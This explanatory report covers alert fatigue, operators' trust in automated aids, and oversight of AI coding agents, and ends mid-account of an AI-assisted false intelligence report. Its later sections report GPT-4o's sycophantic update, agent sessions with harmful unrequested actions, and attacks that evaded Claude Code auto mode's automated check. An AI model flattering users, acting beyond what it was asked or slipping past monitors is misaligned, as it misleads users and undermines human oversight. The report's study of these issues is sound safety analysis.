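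Plants can also silence an alarm without deleting it. Process Online's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* describes three ways:

- *Shelving*: an operator silences the alarm temporarily.
- *Suppression by design*: the system hides the alarm in certain conditions, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off.
- *Out of service*: staff silence the alarm, usually by hand, for a reason such as maintenance.

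In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a hospital asked its doctors about 35 types of alert and then removed two that it judged not critical to safety. One only told doctors that a drug was powerful. The hospital kept the alert that doctors disliked most, which was about a deadline for pharmacists' checks. This was sensible because an alert can be necessary even if doctors find it annoying.

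### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme

Few organisations have reported the results of reviewing many warnings at once. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes one such review, a programme called Clickbusters at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In 2020 the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week and interrupted the user in 42,982 of those cases. Staff accepted the alert in 1.5% of all appearances and in 9.1% of those that interrupted them.

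Volunteers, mostly clinicians trained to modify the records software, each chose one or more alerts and followed ten steps:

1. Examine the alert's rule and what it looks like on screen.
2. Check how often it appears and how often users accept it.
3. Find out who built it, and why.
4. See it as users do, by reading a sample of cases and comments and writing to the people who receive it most.
5. Review the medical evidence.
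6. Decide whether the alert should exist, and how to improve it.
7. Discuss the changes with the people affected.
8. Make the changes in a development copy of the software.
9. Test the alert and release it.
10. Measure the result and share it.

In two rounds of about three months, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. The alerts then appeared 71,227 fewer times a week, a reduction of about 15%. More than half of that reduction (40,813 appearances) came from switching off a single unnecessary alert about chronic illness care. A small team should therefore look first for one or two unnecessary alerts that appear very often.

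VUMC News, the hospital's own news service, reported that the programme had removed 71,227 interrupting alerts a week, but there were only 42,982 to begin with. Many of the removed alerts had never interrupted anyone, so the relief for staff was probably smaller than the total suggests.

The total may also be somewhat too high. Alerts that nobody had changed appeared less often after a round too, partly because of the season and the COVID-19 pandemic, and McCoy and colleagues adjusted for this. If unchanged alerts fell by 20%, the researchers counted only 80% of the fall in the changed ones. This is correct for an alert that someone switched off, but it overstates the effect of changing an alert that still appears. Suppose a changed alert fell from 1,000 appearances to 500. Without the change it would have fallen by 20%, to 800, so the change removed 300 appearances, but the adjustment gives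 400.

The programme awarded points for each step and prizes, including one for the person who removed the most clicks. Such a prize could tempt people to remove useful alerts, although the volunteers left more than a third of the alerts unchanged. An organisation that copies the idea should also reward people who find a missing alert or show that an unpopular one is needed.

The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and volunteers spent from 2 to more than 20 hours. McCoy and colleagues recommend monitoring the quality of care after a change, but they report no patient outcomes. Their study, like the Mayo Clinic study, therefore cannot show whether patients were safer or whether any of the removed alerts would have prevented harm.

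Software can suggest some changes to warnings. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* used Vanderbilt's records of how users responded to alerts to propose new conditions for showing them. The proposals that experts approved could have prevented 9.3% of alert appearances. Vanderbilt's reviewers had already found some of the same improvements by hand. Expert approval is essential because software that learns from users' responses could learn to hide correct warnings that users wrongly dismiss.

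### Why operators have to know about a change

Operators learn from experience when to believe a warning, and they can keep these habits after the warning is changed or retired. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the invented example of a doctor whose software is 95% accurate and reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and continues to trust the software for them.

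The researchers tested the idea with people recruited online, who judged whether objects were defective with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so by the threshold rule advice was worth accepting only if it had more than an 80% chance of being right. Participants could therefore earn money only by learning which kinds of object the AI got wrong. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. People did better if the update only removed errors, but if it also introduced new ones, they did worse than people who had received no update, because they had to relearn when to trust the AI.

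Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose a new version of the invented system catches 160 faults instead of 150, but misses 20 that the old version caught. Its score on faulty cases is 130/150, or 87%. Developers can train a model to avoid such new errors, though training for a very high score can reduce accuracy somewhat.

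Experience alone may not correct operators' trust. In an experiment reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people judged whether images contained more orange or blue, with the help of an automated aid. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Although participants learned the right answer after every image, their reported trust barely changed. Those who started with an accurate aid trusted it more throughout, even after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

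Behaviour may adapt more than trust does. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran a similar experiment without feedback and also recorded how often people changed their answer to match the aid. Trust again stayed level, but people followed the aid somewhat more as it improved and less as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was clear on its own. Both experiments used a simple task in a single session, so they cannot show how long a nurse or technician would take to adjust.

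*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and other research in which a bare notice of an update helped restore trust after failures. Restored trust is useful only if the system is reliable enough to justify it, so the notice should specify which cases the change affects, not just announce that something has changed.

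It should also cover the absence of a warning. If the organisation in the invented example drops the lowest band, 95 of the 9,800 cases without a warning have a fault, compared with 50 of 9,500 before. The risk in such a case nearly doubles, from about 0.5% to 1%, but the screen looks the same as before.

### Releasing a change in stages

The safest way to test a new rule or threshold is to apply it to past cases with known outcomes and count the faults it would have missed. In the invented example, staff would discover the loss of 45 correct warnings before the change affected any operator.

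Staff can then run the new version silently alongside the old one on current cases. The two will agree most of the time, so staff can concentrate their outcome checks on the cases where they differ. After that, a small group of operators can try the new version. McCoy and colleagues recommend making one or a few changes at a time and keeping earlier versions, so staff can restore the old alert if necessary. On the day of release, someone should confirm that the change has taken effect.

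A change in an alert's format needs to be evaluated on several measures, because operators may find the new alert less tiresome but also act on it less. When Duke University's health system redesigned an alert, Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020) compared alert fatigue, clinicians' behaviour and completion of the recommended task over the 19 weeks before and after the change (*A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support*).

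The organisation should decide in advance what result would make it reverse the change. Suppose it retires a warning whose past outcomes nobody recorded, but keeps the warning running silently. It could agree to restore the warning if clearly more than 10% of the silently flagged cases turn out to have a fault. If 11 of the first 70 cases have a fault, the share is 16%, but the 95% interval runs from 9% to 26%, so the true share could still be below 10%. If 45 of 300 have a fault, the interval is 11% to 19%, and the organisation should restore the warning.

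Waiting for 300 cases means leaving up to 45 faults without a visible warning. This may be acceptable for spare pumps. If a missed fault could kill someone, the organisation should keep the warning visible while it collects the outcomes, and retire it only if the outcomes show it is not needed. Operators also need to know when the organisation reverses a change, since some will already have adjusted to it.

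## Telling operators how reliable the system is

Operators can judge a warning better if they know how earlier warnings turned out, but often nobody tells them. In the invented example, the operator of pump 14 would not hear about the loose bracket unless someone passed on the technician's finding. An organisation that records outcomes can share them in several ways:

| What operators receive | What the organisation needs | If outcomes arrive late |
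|---|---|---|
| Result of each case | An outcome for each case, and a way to reach whoever handled it | The operator may have forgotten the case |
| Periodic summary | Outcomes for a representative sample | Still useful if the system hasn't changed since |
| System's record on similar cases | Many past outcomes and a sensible definition of "similar" | Still useful until an update makes the record obsolete |
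| Operator's own record | Each operator's decisions, linked to outcomes | Takes months to build up |
| Training that includes failures | Past mistakes, with the original screens | No problem, because the cases are already settled |

Participants in Li and Steyvers's dots experiment adapted to a misleading AI over 50 rounds, seeing a result after each one. An operator who receives 25 warnings a month would need two months to see 50 results, and each might come a week late because a technician has to open the pump first. A late result should therefore include the original screen and the operator's own note. If results come only from pumps that technicians opened, operators also won't learn that a warning they ignored was right unless the pump breaks down.

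### Results after each case

Wiczorek and Meyer's product-sorting experiment shows how much immediate results help. Half of the students with the good aid (right 90% of the time) and half of those with the poor one (70%) saw "you were right" or "you were wrong" after every decision. Since there were only two possible answers, this also revealed whether the aid had been right. Here d′ measures how well someone tells faulty products from sound ones:

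| d′ | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Students alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Students with the aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Students with the aid and feedback | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, the good aid hardly helped, and the rise from 1.8 to 2.0 could be due to chance. With feedback, students did nearly as well as the aid. Assuming they made both kinds of mistake equally often, they judged about 89% of products correctly, compared with 84% without feedback. Students with the poor aid did worse than they had alone, and feedback made no difference.

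One explanation is that feedback made students follow both aids more, which helps only if the aid is better than the person. The feedback also made students more confident in their decisions, but did not change how much they said they trusted the aid. Half of the products were faulty, so operators who rarely see faults would learn much more slowly than these students did.

Feedback can describe either the system's performance or the operator's. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, compared the two in a target identification task where the automation's reliability changed. Participants who received feedback on the automation adjusted their estimate of its reliability sooner, especially after large and long-lasting changes. Their trust ratings and performance were no better, although an experiment with ten people per group could easily miss a moderate improvement.

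Telling operators to be careful may achieve little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a University of Western Australia study, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about missions for uncrewed vehicles. If their trust was inappropriate, they received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This did not improve their use of the advice. A more transparent display did, and also led to faster decisions and a lower perceived workload. The message did not indicate which advice was likely to be wrong, so we can infer little from this result about feedback that does.

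The outcome of a case can affect trust even when the system performs the same. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose between two pictures, saw an aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

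When the aid contradicted a participant's correct first choice, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched to the aid's wrong answer, but by only 3.7 if they kept the right one. The aid made the same mistake in both cases. Participants probably kept the answers they were surest of, so the outcome may not explain the whole difference.

Correct advice raised trust by only 1.2 to 1.9 points. At these rates, an aid would have to be right about three quarters of the time to keep trust steady. Operators might therefore lose trust in warnings that are right 30% of the time, even if those warnings are worth checking.

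Feedback can counter both effects if it reports whether the warning was correct separately from the outcome, and tells operators how often to expect false alarms. For pump 14, the message could read: "This was a false alarm caused by a loose sensor bracket. About seven in ten warnings are false." After a successful repair, it could read: "The warning was right. The bearing was cracked, and the pump kept running because you had it replaced."

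### Overall accuracy and the record on similar cases

A single accuracy figure describes the average case, but the operator has to decide about a particular one. In the invented example, an operator who knew only that 30% of warnings are right would greatly underestimate how often strong warnings are right and would overestimate the rate for weak ones by a factor of two.

A monthly summary can avoid this by listing each kind of warning separately: "Last month, 45 of 50 strong warnings were right, 60 of 150 medium ones and 45 of 300 weak ones. When there was no warning, about one case in 190 had a fault." The last figure comes from a sample of cases without warnings, so the summary should also give its margin of error.

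Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared an overall accuracy figure with more specific information. They recruited 272 people online to guess whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. One group had no help. The others received advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time:

- One group saw only the advice.
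- One group also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time.
- One group saw the AI's confidence in each prediction.
- One group saw the AI's overall accuracy and how often it had been right about similar people.

All participants practised on ten cases and then judged 40 more, seeing the result after each one. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40. The researchers chose these eight so that the confidence and similar-case figures were low in four, which hinted at the error, and misleadingly high in the other four.

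The last three columns show the odds that participants followed the advice, relative to the group that saw only the advice. The researchers adjusted the odds for age and practice score.

| Group | Correct decisions | Right advice | Wrong advice, low figures | Wrong advice, high figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Right 80% of the time" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
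| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure made people follow the AI more, but their decisions hardly improved. People who saw confidence or similar-case figures did significantly better than people without AI. However, the similar-case group was only 2.5 points ahead of the group that saw only the AI's advice, and that difference could be due to chance.

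Both kinds of specific figure helped people reject wrong advice when the figures were low, but misleadingly high figures made people more likely to follow it than if they had seen no figure.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article about doctors by four of the same researchers and a colleague, describes these results differently. Its abstract says the record on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the original figures do not support this. In those cases, people who saw the record had nearly twice the odds of following the wrong advice as people who saw only the advice. They did somewhat better than the group with confidence scores, but that difference was not statistically significant. The participants in the original study were members of the public guessing incomes, so it can't show how doctors would respond.

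Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to recognise where the AI went wrong, but it was right only 66% of the time. In the invented example, separating pumps from fans is clearly worthwhile, because medium-strength warnings were right three times as often for pumps. If the organisation also divided the pumps by site, age and season, each group might contain only a few cases. The pumps' record of 45 right out of 75 is 60%, with a 95% interval of 49% to 70%. A record of 6 out of 10 is also 60%, but its interval is 31% to 83%. The screen should therefore show the number of cases as well as the percentage.

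An organisation can also describe the system's weak spots in words, such as "often wrong about pumps near the loading bay". *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that such descriptions improved people's accuracy in some tasks. Unexpectedly, part of the gain came from cases outside the weak spots, where the AI was more accurate and people relied on it more. In a task with reviews, people did not do significantly better on the weak spots.

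### Explanations and confidence figures

Many AI systems can now explain their advice in fluent prose. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people decide. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the image. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

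The researchers then gave 100 other students ten harder puzzles each, and 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten in both experiments. Different groups of 20 saw different kinds of help alongside the AI's answer:

| | Written explanation by a language model | Probability of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: right AI answers accepted | 84.2% | 75.8% |
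| Puzzles: wrong AI answers corrected | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Puzzles: correct overall | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions: right AI answers accepted | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Logic questions: wrong AI answers corrected | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Logic questions: correct overall | 72.5% | 47.0% |

The first version of the paper emphasised the puzzles and concluded that explanations made people much less able to correct the AI's errors. The evidence for that conclusion was weaker than it appeared. Each percentage for corrected errors comes from only 80 answers, so students corrected 13 errors with explanations and 30 with probabilities. The paper also gave the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, probably by mistake.

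The researchers revised the paper in August 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). They changed the title and reported that the differences in error correction among the four kinds of help were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). Chance alone would produce differences at least that large about one time in 18. They now conclude that no kind of help was consistently best.

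Even if the gap is real, explanations may still be the better choice for puzzles when the AI is usually right. Students who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its right answers. If these rates stayed the same as the AI's accuracy changed, probabilities would lead to better decisions only when the AI was wrong more than about 28% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get 77% of puzzles right with explanations and 72% with probabilities.

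For the logic questions, explanations were clearly better, and they beat explanations by LSAT experts (55.5% correct overall). Students could compare a written argument with the text of the question, whereas a written account of a visual pattern is harder to check. The probabilities were also less useful for these questions because the AI was often very confident in wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues point out that the experiments differed in several ways, so they can't tell which of these reasons matters most.

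Other studies suggest that explanations can persuade people without helping them judge whether the advice is right. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on people who screened real entries to a social innovation competition. AI recommendations improved their decisions, but adding a written explanation only made them more likely to follow the advice. DHInsights describes a study in which people without medical training made diagnoses with an AI's help. Explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and 14.6% with the answer alone.

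The evidence for showing confidence figures is somewhat better, but the gains are small. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that people were slightly more accurate when they saw the AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction (p = 0.049), and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Miscalibrated figures can do harm, so the organisation should check them with a reliability table before showing them to operators.

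### Training that includes failures

If a system rarely fails, an operator may use it for months before seeing a mistake. Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe earlier experiments in which trust rose slowly while automation worked and fell sharply after one or two failures. Training can show operators typical failures before they encounter one at work.

Real cases make good training material, but a random selection would contain too few misses. In the invented example, a trainee would have to look at about 190 cases with no warning to find one miss. Trainers need to add misses and tell trainees how rare they are, or trainees may expect far too many. A set of 30 cases could include six correct warnings, 14 false ones, five misses and five sound machines with no warning. In this set, 30% of the warnings are correct, as in real use, and there are enough misses to learn from.

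Trainees should practise recognising the conditions in which the system fails, such as a vibration warning while a lorry is unloading, because seeing errors may not be enough. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, all 80 students made 80 practice decisions with an aid and received feedback. Students with the poor aid would have seen about 24 wrong cues. After practice, they trusted their aid less than the other students trusted the good one, but they still relied on it too much.

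The researchers suggest training people to recognise situations that are hard for the system and easy for them. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they did not compare training that included failures with training that did not.

### Who benefits

The same information can help some operators more than others. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers explore how AI can strengthen not replace human collaboration*, one researcher says explaining how an AI reasons is better for less-skilled users, because they can learn its rules and use them in later decisions. An expert may benefit more from evidence to examine. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a display that showed clinicians X-rays with the same label as the AI's diagnosis, so they could compare them with the patient's X-ray. The clinicians' accuracy improved, particularly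 among radiologists who were unsure of their decision.

Professional experience does not prevent over-reliance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study of nurses who judged which patients were emergencies. Compared with working without AI predictions, the nurses performed 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference.

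Averages across many experiments are also discouraging. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* quotes their finding that neither explanations nor confidence figures made a difference on average. The average effect can be near zero even when the same information helps in one task and harms in another, as Cohen and colleagues' results suggest. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

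Telling operators the result after each case is probably the best choice when outcomes arrive quickly and the system is better than the operator. If the operator is better, the organisation should improve or retire the system, since feedback did not stop students from following a poor aid. When outcomes are slow, well-calibrated confidence figures or a record on similar cases are more practical, though the gain in Behzad and colleagues' experiment was only a few percentage points. Explanations make most sense when the operator can quickly check them against the case.

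Most of this evidence comes from students and people recruited online, so an organisation should test any new display on its own operators. It could introduce the display at some sites first and compare how often operators there act on correct and false warnings.

### The operator's own record

Operators can learn from their mistakes only if someone points them out. A monthly score would do this poorly because, like a ranking of the operators at site A, it would mostly reflect chance. A short list of correct warnings that the operator overrode, with the sensor readings and outcomes, would be more useful. The list should also include false warnings that the operator followed and some good decisions.

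A record meant for learning can become surveillance if managers see it, and operators may then change their behaviour to look good. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 freelance workers who categorised images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who received a second, better-paid job. The evaluator saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's.

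Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. When switching was visible, they spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

An organisation needs rules against using such records to punish people, but rules alone may not reassure them. In Almog's study, the effect persisted even though workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in the same task with the same kind of help. It also persisted when workers were told that the evaluator knew about their good track record.

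The workers had some reason to worry. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate each other, and they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though each rater's pay depended only on the other person's accuracy.

If hospital or factory managers criticise staff for overriding alerts, staff may follow alerts they believe are wrong. Compliance would then appear to improve in the log while over-reliance increased. It is safer to show individual cases only to the operator concerned, or to a trainer they choose, and to give managers combined figures for a group large enough to hide each person's decisions.

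## Checking reliance on AI assistants and agents

An AI assistant writes answers, summaries or code. An agent can also use tools to act, for example by running programs, changing files or sending messages. The operator still makes decisions, such as whether to send a drafted letter or allow a command, and can still rely on the system too much or too little. Reliance is harder to measure here than in an alert system, because some entries in an alert log have no exact counterpart for assistants and agents.

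| Alert system | Assistant or agent |
|---|---|
| Score and fixed threshold | Operator's instructions, model version, settings, sources consulted |
| Warning that is right or false | Answer that may be partly right |
| Miss | Important fact left out, or harmful action the agent took without asking |
| Override | Edit, refusal, interruption or later reversal |
| Operator's judgement beforehand | Usually nothing |

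The last row is the hardest to check because people often ask an assistant for a repair plan when they don't have one, so nobody can tell whether they gave up a better plan of their own. An organisation can ask a random sample of operators to write down a short answer before they consult the assistant. For longer work, it is probably better to randomly assign some tasks to be done without the assistant and compare the results.

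### Checking finished work

Suppose an assistant drafts repair instructions for pumps. The organisation picks 200 drafts at random, including any that technicians discarded, and keeps both the original and the final version. Two experts grade each draft by looking for errors that matter, such as a false statement or a missing safety step. They don't compare it with a reference answer, because there are many good ways to write the same instructions.

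In this invented sample, the experts find a serious error in 20 of 200 drafts. Technicians had corrected or discarded 12 of those 20 (60%, 95% interval 39% to 78%) and had changed the substance of 18 of the 180 sound drafts (10%). These separate rates are more useful than the overall edit rate of 15%, which is as ambiguous as an override rate. Eight drafts still went through with serious errors. The experts should grade the final versions too, because a technician can fix one error and introduce another.

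Recording reversals, such as a restored file or a withdrawn report, takes no effort. But reversals only reveal errors that somebody noticed, so a team that trusts the assistant completely will have very few. This makes them more useful for deciding what to investigate than for measuring the assistant's accuracy.

With agents, the experts should sample whole tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 50 independent steps, only 61% of tasks will be free of errors.

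An AI assistant's convenience is a poor guide to the quality of the decisions people make with it. In an experiment by Figliè and colleagues, industrial decision-makers who used an AI chatbot reported less mental effort than those who used a dashboard, and finished the easier tasks faster. Neither group was consistently more accurate, and the chatbot's advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex.

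### Two teams with the same approval rate

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all the commands are fine, or that people click "approve" without reading them. Suppose two teams each receive 10,000 requests, of which 200 are unsound.

| Invented example | Attentive team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound requests refused | 150 of 200 (75%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
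| Sound requests refused | 150 of 9,800 (1.5%) | 294 of 9,800 (3%) |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Share of refusals that were justified | 50% | 2% |
| d′ | about 2.8 | 0 |

Even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of these requests.

The easiest way to tell the teams apart is to check their refusals. If experts review 50 refusals from each team, they should find about 25 justified ones from the first and one from the second. They also have to sample approvals to find out how many unsound commands got through. A sample of 1,000 approvals from each team should contain about 5 unsound commands for the first and 20 for the second.

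### What Claude Code users approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Earlier that year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The company's main evidence for inattention is that users reject 39% of the plans the same product shows them for larger pieces of work. This suggests that people read some of what the agent proposes. But a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, so we would expect users to reject plans more often even if they read everything equally carefully.

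The 97% also leaves out actions that never led to a request. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. One click on "don't ask again" can cover hundreds of later commands, so an organisation should log the actions these rules allow as well as the clicks.

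### A trial with planted dangerous commands

To measure inattention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the request.

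Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses an automated check to decide whether an action can go ahead. It blocked 937 of them (89%).

The published counts are consistent with each other, and they allow a further calculation:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

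A second check adds little when the person doing it approves almost everything. If a command had needed both approvals to run, the testers' reviews would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

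The trial is strong evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a permission request, but weaker evidence about developers at work, who have their own files to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them, as Claude Code users in general do, their d′ would be about 0.8, and they would have had some ability to spot the danger. If they refused 14%, their d′ would be about zero.

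Anthropic used the results to support a product change, so outside replication would be valuable. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent verification of the company's wider security claims.

An organisation can run a smaller version with its own developers. The developers should agree to the tests beforehand without knowing when to expect them, as with the test images in airport screening. The planted command must be unable to run. With 50 developers and two tests each, 14 refusals would give a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem in the group. The tests should include some unusual but safe commands, so that developers who refuse everything unfamiliar aren't mistaken for skilled ones.

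Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing than the trial because users choose the mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts for Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand when working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious damage, whichever method of checking is better.

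### Do fewer requests weaken oversight?

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. One objection to agents that rarely pause for operator input is that operators lose the chance to stop a mistake early, and later have to judge a large piece of finished work without having seen how it was produced. One of Vorwerck's interviewees, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once. He also started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked unattended until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning.

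Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of how people use Claude Code to argue that people can oversee an agent without approving every step, provided they can intervene when it matters. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

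The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still paying attention, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. When Claude itself classified the interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who had poor results may also have given up before they became "experienced".

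The company's internal data support the reply better because they include results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions were probably reasonable if the agent needed less correction. An organisation that doesn't record how often its agent succeeds can't draw that conclusion from a fall in interventions.

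The reply works well for code that somebody will review before using it. It fails for actions that do immediate damage, such as sending a customer's data to the wrong address. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and classified 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt someone once in every 125 actions, which might leave people enough attention to read the request. However, Claude did the classifying, and if it labelled an irreversible action harmless, nobody would be asked about it. Anthropic also estimated that a human was involved in 73% of actions. Long tasks contribute more actions, so the share of tasks that involved a human could be different.

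Some customers already set similar limits. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. His approach makes agents somewhat less useful, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a dangerous request.

An automated check also needs monitoring, because it can miss things and raise false alarms. After the AI safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic revised it and Apollo tested the new version on new attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. After every update, experts should therefore review a sample of the actions the check allows as well as those it blocks.

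### Why ratings can reward agreement

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are much cheaper to collect than expert reviews. But people usually rate an answer before they know whether it was right, and they may rate it higher because it agrees with them.

Suppose users ask an assistant 1,000 questions, 100 of which rest on a mistaken belief. One version of the assistant always corrects the mistake, and another always agrees with it. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of corrections and 80% of all other answers. The first version therefore receives 780 thumbs-up and the second receives 800, although the second gives 100 more wrong answers. A developer who trained the assistant on these ratings would make it more agreeable, and it would correct fewer of its users' mistaken beliefs.

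The relative measures of reliance would miss this problem, because the user and the assistant agree from the start.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable, a fault often called sycophancy. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

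During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring responses. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

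Before the update was released, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so sycophantic answers could score well in it, as they had in training.

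OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release. Other organisations can compare how users rate right and wrong answers in an expert-checked sample. They can also ask the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once stating a mistaken belief, and see whether the answer changes. A thumbs-down is still worth investigating because it usually means something went wrong, but a rise in thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that the answers have improved.

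### The false report about a Chinese ship

An error can become harder to catch when one person's AI-assisted work goes to others as an ordinary document. Lillis and Cohen reported such a case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026). In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

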